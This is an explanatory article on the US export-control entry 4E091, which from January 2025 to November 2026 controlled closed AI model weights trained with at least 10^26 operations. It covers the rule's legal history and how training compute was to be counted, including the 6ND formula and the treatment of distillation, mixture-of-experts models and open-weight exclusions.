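# Export-control classification of AI model weights by training compute

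## How US export classification works, and what became of the model-weights rule

From 13 January 2025 to 19 November 2026, US export regulations classified some artificial intelligence (AI) models by the amount of computation used to train them. They did so through entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of civilian and dual-use items that may need permission for export. The entry covered the weights (learned numerical values) of closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these controls, created the entry, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and deleted it eighteen months after that without ever having enforced it.

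The entry still matters because a wilful violation of US export controls is a crime. The amount of computation used to train a model could therefore, in principle, have determined whether sending its weights to another country was an offence.

### The statute, the regulations and the list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, and directs him to do so mainly through the Department of Commerce. Commerce acts through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA also lets Commerce keep the Commerce Control List and require licences for the items on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for Congress, outlined this scheme in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

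Every entry on the list has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Equipment has an A in that position, and software has a D. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, in the electronics category, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99 and usually need no licence.

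Exporters classify their own items by comparing them with the technical description in each entry, and they can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure. Whether they need a licence depends on the item's code, but also on why the government controls the item, whether that reason applies to the destination, who will receive the item, and for what purpose. Exporters who need a licence may still qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Otherwise they must apply to BIS, which starts from a published presumption of approval or denial for some destinations and reviews other applications case by case.

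A licence can be required for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. If a developer in California sends a copy of controlled weights to a data centre in Norway, that is an export. If the Norwegian operator later copies the file to a site in Brazil, that is a reexport, a movement from one foreign country to another, and US rules can still apply. If the operator gives the file to a different Norwegian company, the change of user is an in-country transfer. None of these requires a physical shipment. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, while taking the view that a foreigner who only uses software on a US server, and cannot download it, has not received an export.

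### Weights, training and 10^26 operations

BIS explained the technology in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the interim final rule that created 4E091, generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations to produce text, images or some other output. The weights are numbers that make the results of certain operations count for more or less than others. Before training, a model's weights and outputs are useless. During training, the developer feeds the model large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights to improve them. BIS described the trained weights as valuable intellectual property because a model's design and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than a new set of weights is to train.

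An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days at that speed, but real clusters run well below their peak and would take longer. The total number of operations, called training compute, measures the work that went into a model. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as many operations as a large one trained on less, so training compute does not show how many weights a model has. The technical notes to 4E091 specified which operations to count.

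### Why BIS adopted the rule

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, US export controls on AI dealt with hardware. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and in October 2023 it extended those controls to more countries. The controls were meant to keep foreign military and intelligence services from building advanced AI. But a government that could not buy the chips might still obtain a model trained by someone else, which the controls did not address. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added what the law firm Steptoe called the "first-ever export controls on AI model weights".

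BIS based its case for the rule on what future models might enable. It cited a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support advanced military applications and powerful cyber operations, assist mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar conclusion about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. BIS also argued that any export of an advanced model, even to a careful recipient in an allied country, adds to the risk that a hostile state will steal or divert it. Its evidence of actual diversion came from press and other public reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. For weights, it relied instead on the argument that a thief can copy a file and send it anywhere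 at once.

In the same document, BIS also acknowledged that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that US developers might have to store models abroad to serve customers there. ECRA requires controls to focus on core technologies and treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security. BIS therefore varied the rule by country. It gave the easiest terms to 19 listed destinations, which were the United States and 18 allies and partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. It kept the strict existing chip rules for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. All other countries faced terms in between, with national limits on how much advanced computing power they could import under licence. Published weights stayed outside the controls, and BIS put no new restriction on using a model over the internet.

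The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until 15 January 2026 for a few of the conditions on data centres. It said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

### The announcement of May 2025

Two days before the compliance date, Commerce issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). In it, BIS said Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also said it "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission" and would later issue a replacement.

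BIS said briefly that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Kessler called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The diplomatic complaint applies most strongly to the limits on chips. The release contains no argument specific to weights, such as that 10^26 operations was the wrong threshold or that weights were unsuited to licensing. Commerce dropped 4E091 with the rest of the rule and gave no separate judgment on it.

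The rule, including 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules, because an agency cannot delete a regulation by press release. Many accounts still date the rule's end to that week, such as Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*, and the headline on Commerce's own release encouraged the mistake. The wording of the release also varied. GAO later found that it described the rescission as "announced" on the web page of 13 May and as "initiated" in a PDF dated 12 May. Commerce told GAO that it meant "initiated", in the sense of starting a rulemaking process. More than a year later, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the rule as awaiting formal rescission.

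The rule thus still required exporters to obtain licences, but the government had said it would not enforce that requirement. Another law firm, Pillsbury, observed that this left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The later removal of the entry does not settle whether the government could still bring a criminal case over something done in that period.

### The replacement that BIS withdrew

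On 26 February 2026 BIS sent the promised replacement, a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the unit of the White House budget office that reviews regulations before publication. BIS withdrew it on 13 March. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, records both dates and quotes the government's published agenda of planned rules, in which BIS said only that it intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue something "more streamlined".

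The budget office's website gave no reason for the withdrawal. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. If so, it kept the most contested feature of the rule it was meant to replace. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the withdrawal the administration's latest "backpedaling". A US official told Freifeld that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft".

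### GAO's decision

In the meantime, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the May 2025 press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 act requires agencies to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. If the press release was a rule, Commerce had to give Congress that opportunity before putting its policy into effect.

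Commerce answered on 30 January 2026 that the release was not final because it had only opened a process that would end in a regulation. It relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 federal appeals court decision under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce also said that the instruction not to enforce only informed the public how it meant to use its discretion.

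GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the announcement, and addressed separately two issues that the press release had combined. On the rescission, GAO agreed with Commerce that there was no final action to review, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal a regulation. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes those steps.

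GAO reached the opposite conclusion about non-enforcement. The instruction to officials was definite and already in effect, and Commerce could not identify any draft, comment period or other procedure that might still change it. GAO considered the *Soundboard* test irrelevant because courts use it to decide when a private party may sue, while the Congressional Review Act protects Congress's oversight of agencies. The policy came from an agency, applied to everyone the export-control rule covered, had future effect and changed the government's position, so it was a rule under the Act unless one of the Act's exceptions applied.

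The closest of these exempts rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce cited earlier decisions in which GAO had found no reviewable rule, including a 2018 decision on a Justice Department memorandum that ordered "zero-tolerance" prosecution of illegal entry. GAO replied that the memorandum had redirected prosecutors but left everyone's obligations under immigration law unchanged. It made the same point about a 2024 student-loan case, in which the Department of Education had suspended penalties for missed payments for twelve months, but the payments remained due and interest continued to accrue. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside a whole system of licences, reports and exceptions for every company. GAO also quoted the department's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace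 and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that outsiders were unaffected. It concluded that the policy was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

Commerce's argument is stronger than this outcome suggests. The duty to obtain a licence for controlled weights remained in the regulations, just as the borrowers' duty to pay remained in their contracts, and GAO relied on the remaining licence duty when it found the rescission incomplete. But Commerce suspended more, because the borrowers still faced a fixed date and a growing debt, while an exporter of weights faced no consequence from BIS as long as the policy lasted. GAO could only advise, so it could not make Commerce submit the policy or resume enforcement. 4E091 remained valid law, although BIS had promised not to enforce it.

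### Removal in November 2026

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that it published and brought into force on 19 November 2026. In the summary, BIS describes the repeal as formalising the rescission of May 2025 and adds that the older rule "has never been enforced". The new rule mainly addresses companies from China and other arms-embargoed destinations that could not import advanced chips and had been renting computing power from data centres in third countries instead. It requires a licence when a data centre supplies such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

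Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept two parts: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision that brings certain foreign-made chips under US control. 4E091 was among the parts removed.

BIS has not replaced the model-weights rule with another control on weights. The changes it lists in the remote access rule concern chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that run them. According to press accounts, the draft withdrawn in March was also about chips. BIS has returned to controlling the means of training a model. A company exporting the weights of a closed model must still comply with the rest of the EAR, but how it classifies them no longer depends on the number of operations used to train the model.

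## Counting the operations that made model weights controlled

The heading of 4E091 defined the controlled item as "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Under it, BIS put three technical notes that defined parameters and operations and set out how to count operations when a model was trained on data generated by another model. Two further notes exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best published one. Training with at least 10^26 operations was therefore necessary for a model to fall under the entry, but not sufficient.

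### Where the number came from

The figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order told Commerce to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. The reports would cover training plans, protection of the model weights, and safety test results. Commerce was to decide which models to include. Until it did, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (Integer operations use whole numbers, and floating-point operations are how computers usually handle fractions and very large numbers.) The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also used 10^26 in a plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained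 large models.

The number thus began as a temporary threshold for deciding who had to report, and the order does not explain how its drafters chose it. BIS kept the figure when it proposed detailed reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It noted that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that at most 15 companies had models or computing clusters large enough to report.

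Four months later BIS used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to decide who needed a licence. It thought a lower threshold would be ineffective because models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It also said that government experts expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS did not carry over the lower threshold for biological models.

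AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a page in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the executive order as defunct. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not affect the entry, because BIS had written the number into the export regulations and relied on ECRA for its authority.

The order and the 2024 proposal both covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, which explains the legal text that follows, BIS wrote "more than" in several places and "10^26 or more" in another. The entry, which was the binding text, used "10^26 or more". The two wordings differ only for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, and no developer counts operations that precisely.

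### What counted as a parameter

BIS defined parameters as "any value learned during training", such as weights and biases. Biases are numbers that a model adds to its intermediate results. The definition leaves out the model's code and the settings that developers choose, such as the number of layers or the size of the adjustments that the optimisation algorithm makes.

The entry set no minimum number of parameters. Its threshold applied to the number of operations used to train the model, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting a file of weights into pieces. Each piece would still have held parameters for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

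Adapters are harder to classify. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model and stores in a separate file. Training it may take a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, but its weights are useful only with the large model. An adapter fits the phrase "parameters for an artificial intelligence model" well if "model" means the combination of the two, and poorly if the adapter is a separate product. BIS did not address the point.

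### Which operations counted

The definition of operations covered pre-training and "any subsequent training", so the count accumulated over the model's life. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large and general body of data. Fine-tuning, BIS's example of later training, trains the model further on a smaller, more specialised set. If a developer used 9.8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and a customer used another 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total was 1.01 × 10^26, which put the fine-tuned weights above the threshold. A copy saved before fine-tuning remained below it, even if the two models had similar abilities.

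The definition did not depend on where the training took place or how many companies shared it. BIS plainly knew that developers might divide the work. Its conditions for approved data-centre operators, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), barred them from training a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" outside the listed destinations without permission.

Exporters had to count the operations for every step of training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This phrase matters because the arithmetic that a model's design requires can differ from what the machines perform. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a common example. Training produces many intermediate results, which can overfill a chip's memory, so developers may discard some and recompute them when needed. The paper therefore distinguishes "model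 FLOPs", the floating-point operations that the design requires, from "hardware FLOPs", which include the repeated work.

In the most thorough version of this technique, the machines run every calculation of the model's outputs twice. That raises the work by about a third, so a run designed to take 9 × 10^25 operations actually takes 1.2 × 10^26. The better reading of 4E091 is that only the 9 × 10^25 counted, because the machines repeat the calculations to cope with limited memory. The opposing argument is that BIS defined operations as those "used for" training, and the machines did use the extra ones.

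BIS excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data" from the count. Curation includes removing duplicates, filtering out poor material and choosing the mix of sources. Developers often have an AI model score millions of documents for quality, which takes a lot of computation, but none of it counted towards the threshold.

### The 6ND formula

BIS illustrated the count with a one-layer model that connects every input to every output and has no biases. With *I* inputs and *O* outputs, the model has *N* = *I* × *O* weights, so three inputs and two outputs give six weights.

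In the forward pass, the model computes its outputs from a piece of data. To get each output, it multiplies every input by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. Each weight therefore takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. A layer with *N* weights needs 2*N* operations, so the layer with six weights needs 12.

In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the weights to reduce the error in the outputs. It makes two calculations for each layer. One finds how the error depends on each weight, which shows how to adjust that weight. The other finds how the error depends on each input to the layer, which the program needs in order to repeat the process for the layer before. As *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains, each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The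 backward pass therefore costs 4*N* operations and the two passes together cost 6*N*. For *D* pieces of data, the total is:

**training operations = 6 × *N* × *D***

In a language model, a piece of data is a token, a word or part of a word. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is a little over a third of the threshold, so 4E091 did not cover the model's weights. The developer would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

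A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Then *D* = 20*N*, and the total becomes 120*N*². Setting this equal to 10^26 gives about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often choose fewer parameters and more data. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after about 238 trillion tokens. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, *D* counts the tokens in every pass, because each pass repeats the computation.

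The formula depends on counting conventions that vary among researchers. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a way of training language models, assumes the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward pass, which makes the total 4*ND*. The paper also mentions that a multiply-accumulate could be counted as one operation, because some chips perform it in one step. That would halve BIS's 6*ND* to 3*ND*. A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations by BIS's method would fall below the threshold under either convention, at 8 × 10^25 with *ELECTRA*'s count for the backward pass and 6 × 10^25 with multiply-accumulates counted as one operation.

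BIS chose between these conventions in its example, though less firmly than it could have. The 2024 reporting proposal had stated that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. In 4E091, BIS counted it that way only within the example, and with the proviso "assuming floating point arithmetic". That proviso might have given a developer that trained with integers a weak argument for counting each pair once. It is weak because an integer multiplication followed by an integer addition is also two mathematical operations, and the executive order had treated integer and floating-point operations alike.

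A more practical difficulty is that 6*ND* is exact only for BIS's simple layer. Most language models are transformers, which also compare each token with others in the same passage, a step called attention. The comparisons take operations that do not correspond to any particular weight. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives a fuller formula, which amounts to multiplying 6*ND* by:

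**1 + *s*/6*h* + *v*/12*hL***

Here *s* is the passage length in tokens, *h* is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), *v* is its vocabulary size and *L* is its number of layers. The last term is usually small in a large model. The attention term, *s*/6*h*, grows with passage length. For a model with a width of 16,384, it adds about 8 percent when passages are 8,192 tokens long and 133 percent when they are 131,072 tokens long, although some designs reduce this by comparing fewer tokens.

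Exporters had to count all steps, so the total had to include the attention operations. An extra 8 percent would not have changed the classification of the model with 400 billion parameters, but it would have raised a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations by the short formula to 1.03 × 10^26, above the control threshold.

### Data generated by other models

A developer can train a very large model, have it write millions of answers or documents, and then train a second model on the results. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities at much lower cost, a technique known as distillation. If only the second model's own training had counted, a developer could have used distillation to produce capable weights that needed no licence. The third technical note narrowed this route by adding some of the operations behind the data. The calculation went as follows:

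1. Find the share of the new model's training operations that involved unpublished data from a single generating model. If the share was 10 percent or less, add nothing.
2. If the share was higher, add the operations that the generating model used to produce the data.
3. If the generating model's own weights were also unpublished, add all the operations used to train it.

The share depended on training operations, not the amount of data. A developer that trained on the generated documents three times and everything else once had to count the generated documents three times.

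Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and spends 40 percent of them on unpublished data from another model. The weights of that other model are unpublished too. Its training took 8 × 10^25 operations, and generating the data took 10^25. Since 40 percent is more than 10 percent, the developer adds both figures, and the total is 1.4 × 10^26. The new model's weights are over the line. Small changes to the facts give very different totals:

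| Facts | Operations counted | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 + 1 + 8 = 14 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The generating model's weights are published | 5 + 1 = 6 × 10^25 | No |
| The generated data are published | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| The generated data account for only 10 percent of training | 5 × 10^25 | No |

At a share of 10 percent, the developer added none of the generating model's training operations, and just above 10 percent it added all 8 × 10^25. In the example, the generating model took more operations to train than the new one, yet its weights remained outside the entry at 8 × 10^25, while the new model's weights were inside. A developer could therefore have sent the generating model abroad without a licence under 4E091 but would have needed authorisation to send the new one.

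BIS did not say whether the 10 percent applied to the new model's own training or to the total after the additions, but only the first reading gives a consistent answer. If generated data made up 20 percent of the new model's training in the example, that would be 10^25 operations, or about 7 percent of the enlarged total of 1.4 × 10^26. Under the second reading, that share would be too small to justify the additions, but removing them would bring it back to 20 percent, which would justify them again.

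BIS treated different versions of one generating model, such as fine-tuned variants and the intermediate copies called checkpoints, as a single model, so a developer could not stay under 10 percent by dividing the work among near-identical copies. If a developer used several distinct generating models, all unpublished, it added only the training operations of the one that had used the most. For example, a model might be trained with 10^25 operations, 20 percent of them on data from a model that took 8 × 10^25 to train and another 20 percent on data from one that took 6 × 10^25. Excluding the operations used to generate the data, the total is 9 × 10^25, compared with 1.5 × 10^26 if the training of both generating models had counted.

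This part of the note is loosely drafted. BIS referred to "multiple models" whose data accounted for more than 10 percent of the training, which could mean each model or all of them combined. If three unrelated models each supplied 6 percent, none of them passed 10 percent alone, but together they supplied 18 percent. It is also unclear whether an exporter had to add the operations used to generate the data for every model or only for the largest.

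Finally, BIS ruled that "No actual training 'operation' should be counted more than once". In its example, model A helps train models B and C, which both help train model D. Suppose A took 6 × 10^25 operations and each of the others took 10^25. Adding B's total to C's would count A's operations twice and give D a total of 1.5 × 10^26. Counting them once gives 9 × 10^25. If B and C are both unpublished, the largest-model rule also excludes one of them, leaving 8 × 10^25 plus the operations used to generate the data.

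The line between curation, which did not count, and generation, which might, is not always clear. *BeyondWeb*, from the data-preparation company Datology AI, describes a system in which a model rewrites web documents to make them more useful for training. The company calls this the synthetic part of its "pretraining data curation pipeline". Under 4E091, calling it curation should not have mattered. Rewriting documents, unlike only selecting them, generates training data, and the specific rule on generated data should prevail over the general exclusion for curation. However, BIS did not state which provision took priority.

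### Hard cases

The notes do not mention several common designs and training methods, but the definitions settle some of these cases. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few. Such a model might have 2 trillion parameters and use 100 billion of them for any one token. If its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, 6*ND* gives 2.4 × 10^26 operations when *N* includes all the parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 when it includes only the active ones. The lower figure is correct because BIS defined operations as those used for training, and an expert performs none for a token it does not process. The formula is consistent with this, since BIS derived it for a "densely connected" layer, in which every weight is used on every piece of data. If such a model had reached the threshold, all 2 trillion parameters would have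 been subject to control, because all are learned values.

Quantised copies of controlled weights were very likely controlled too. Quantisation rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory, for example 4 bits instead of 16. This changes the values that the model learned, but not the number of operations used to train it, which was the basis for the threshold. For foreign-made weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule brought under US control in some circumstances, BIS stated that the controlled item included versions modified through fine-tuning or quantisation. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, interprets this to mean that such changes do not affect the weights' status. BIS did not say the same of American weights, but it would make little sense for rounding to free an American model from a control that still applied to a rounded foreign one.

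Before a large training run, developers usually train smaller models to test their methods, and sometimes they abandon a full-sized run and start again. The operations in those runs trained other models, whose weights the developer discarded. The heading of 4E091 referred to the operations used to train the model in question, so operations from the discarded runs should not count, even if lessons from them shaped the final design.

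The count is less clear when training becomes unstable and the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, then continues with different settings. Suppose the steps that led to the finished weights took 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and the abandoned stretch took another 5 × 10^24. The abandoned work is not reflected in the final weights, which favours leaving it out. But it was part of the same pre-training, and BIS wanted all steps in that process counted. Including it brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The notes do not resolve the question.

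Reinforcement learning raises a larger problem of the same kind. The model writes many answers to a question, a grading program scores them, and the optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustments clearly counted as subsequent training, but writing the answers also takes computation. This requires only forward passes, at about 2*N* operations per token, yet it can take more computation than the adjustments if the developer discards most of the answers.

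There are two ways to treat the answers under 4E091. One is to regard writing them as a step in the training process, since the method cannot work without it, and to count every operation. The other is to treat the answers as data generated by a version of the same model. In that case the cost of writing them counts only if training on such data makes up more than 10 percent of the model's training operations. (The model's earlier training is already in the total, and the ban on double counting keeps it from going in again.)

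Suppose a model uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 5 × 10^24 for adjustments during reinforcement learning, and 1.5 × 10^25 for writing answers. If writing answers is a training step, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. If the answers are generated data, the adjustments account for under 6 percent of the training, so the operations used to write the answers are not counted and the total is 9 × 10^25. The phrase "all steps" favours the higher figure. In its 2024 proposal, BIS defined training to include reinforcement learning from human feedback but did not say whether that included writing the answers, and it did not define training in 4E091.

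The notes offer the least guidance on merged models. Developers sometimes combine two models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation and can produce a model with some of the strengths of both. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes two copies with 1.5 × 10^25 operations each. Each copy totals 9.5 × 10^25 operations and is outside the entry. Their average depends on all the training behind both copies, which totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations if the shared pre-training is counted once.

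Adding up the operations is the natural approach, because every number in the merged file reflects both rounds of fine-tuning. But the merged model was produced by averaging, which is not training. When several models generated data, BIS's approach was to count only the largest. Doing the same here would leave the merged model at 9.5 × 10^25, though BIS confined that approach to generated data. The developer would have had to ask BIS for a ruling on whether averaging two uncontrolled files had produced a controlled one.

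## Exclusions for published weights and for less capable closed models

Two notes at the end of 4E091 excluded some weights even when training had reached 10^26 operations. Note 1 excluded published weights and lightly retrained versions of them. Note 2 excluded the weights of closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model.

### What counted as published

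The EAR treat technology as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it. Posting a file on an open website is usually enough. BIS applied this existing definition to weights, so a developer could publish the weights of any model, or export weights that were already public, without a licence.

Whether a model's weights count as published could depend on the terms of release. The law firm WilmerHale, in its guide *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), expected many open-weight models to qualify, "depending on the terms of their license". A model should qualify if its licence lets anyone copy and share the weights as long as they credit the developer. It probably does not qualify if the licence forbids sharing, or if the developer releases the weights only to researchers it approves one by one. Letting the public use a model, for example through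 a chatbot, does not publish its weights if they stay on the developer's servers.

### Retraining a published model

Companies often download published weights, train them further on their own data and keep the resulting weights private. BIS left these unpublished weights outside the entry if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the Note 2 figure, whichever was higher. The Note 2 figure is the number of operations needed to match the best published model.

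In the preamble, BIS gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25. The two versions produce different allowances only when the Note 2 figure is below 10^26:

| Note 2 figure | 25 percent of it | Allowance in the entry | Allowance in the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

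The entry was the binding text, so the fixed amount was 2.5 × 10^25.

The allowance mattered for a retrained model only if its total training compute, including that of the published model it came from, reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Since the allowance covered up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of retraining, it made a difference only if training the published model had taken at least 7.5 × 10^25.

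The allowance covered all training since publication, whoever did it. Suppose one company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a large published model and sells the result privately to a second company, which adds 2 × 10^25 more. The second company's model has then had 4 × 10^25 operations of training since publication, which exceeds an allowance of 2.5 × 10^25. If the first company had published its version, only the second company's 2 × 10^25 would have counted against the allowance.

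It is not entirely clear what the 25 percent applies to. BIS tied it to the training operations "defined in Note 2", which could mean either the entry's ordinary Note 2 or its second technical note, where BIS defined "operations". If it means the technical note, the 25 percent would apply to a model's own training. The ordinary Note 2 is the better reading, because it comes directly after Note 1 and gives a specific number.

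### How the threshold could rise

An exporter applying Note 2 had to follow three steps:

1. Identify the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Compare that figure with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer, 4E091 did not control its weights.

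The heading still required at least 10^26 operations, so for a closed model the two provisions together amounted to this:

**effective threshold = 10^26 or the Note 2 figure, whichever is higher**

With the Note 2 figure at 6 × 10^25, the threshold stayed at 10^26. If someone then published a much better model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be controlled. BIS would not have to amend the rule, and the publisher could be a company in any country, including China.

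The threshold depended partly on the capability of the best published model, not on that of the model being exported. In the preamble, BIS described the exclusion more simply, as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose the Note 2 figure is 2 × 10^26 operations, and an inefficient developer uses 2.5 × 10^26 to train a model that scores below the best published one. The preamble's description would exclude the model's weights, but the note leaves them controlled. If another developer uses efficient secret methods to beat every published model with only 1.8 × 10^26 operations, the note excludes that model's weights, although the preamble's description would not.

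In the rule's preamble, BIS justified the exclusion by saying that nobody has a reason to divert a closed model weaker than one that is free to download. This reasoning supports excluding the wasteful developer's model rather than the efficient developer's, but the note did the reverse. BIS knew that training methods differed in efficiency, because it also wrote in the preamble that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computation.

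BIS also provided that the Note 2 figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If researchers published a method that halved the compute needed to match the best open model, the figure would not change, and models outside the entry would stay outside it. It is less clear what happened when a new open model took the lead. Suppose the old leader had set the figure at 2 × 10^26, and the latest published methods could match the new leader with 1.2 × 10^26. Recalculating would lower the figure even though the best open model had improved. Since better methods caused the fall, the figure should have stayed at 2 × 10^26. BIS did not address falls with other causes, such as a change in which benchmarks people used.

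### Who worked out the figure

The note let exporters establish that a model was excluded either by classifying it themselves, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or by asking BIS to classify it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review recommended asking BIS to any exporter who found it difficult to compare a closed model with a published one.

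BIS is not known to have published guidance on Note 2 in the 22 months that the entry existed, and no technical opinion from the two bodies is publicly known. BIS had little reason to calculate the figure after it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Soon afterwards, in June 2025, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tests models but has a mandate centred on industry standards and national security.

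An exporter who followed the note literally could only ask BIS, because there was no guidance or opinion to rely on. Exporters who tried to classify a model themselves would have had to choose the benchmarks, then estimate the cost of reproducing a competitor's model with methods they might never have tried. Whether such a test gives a defendant fair notice is a question of criminal law.

### The open models of late 2026

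Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by a benchmarking firm, combines results from many tests into a single score. In November 2026 the four highest-scoring open-weight models all came from Chinese companies. All four are mixture-of-experts models, so *N* in the 6*ND* formula is the number of active parameters. By that formula, they would have reached 10^26 operations only after training on the following amounts of data:

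| Model | Score | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 | 104 billion | 160 trillion |
| Tencent Hy4 | 327 | 50.2 billion | 332 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 324 | 16 billion | 1,042 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 323 | 40 billion | 417 trillion |

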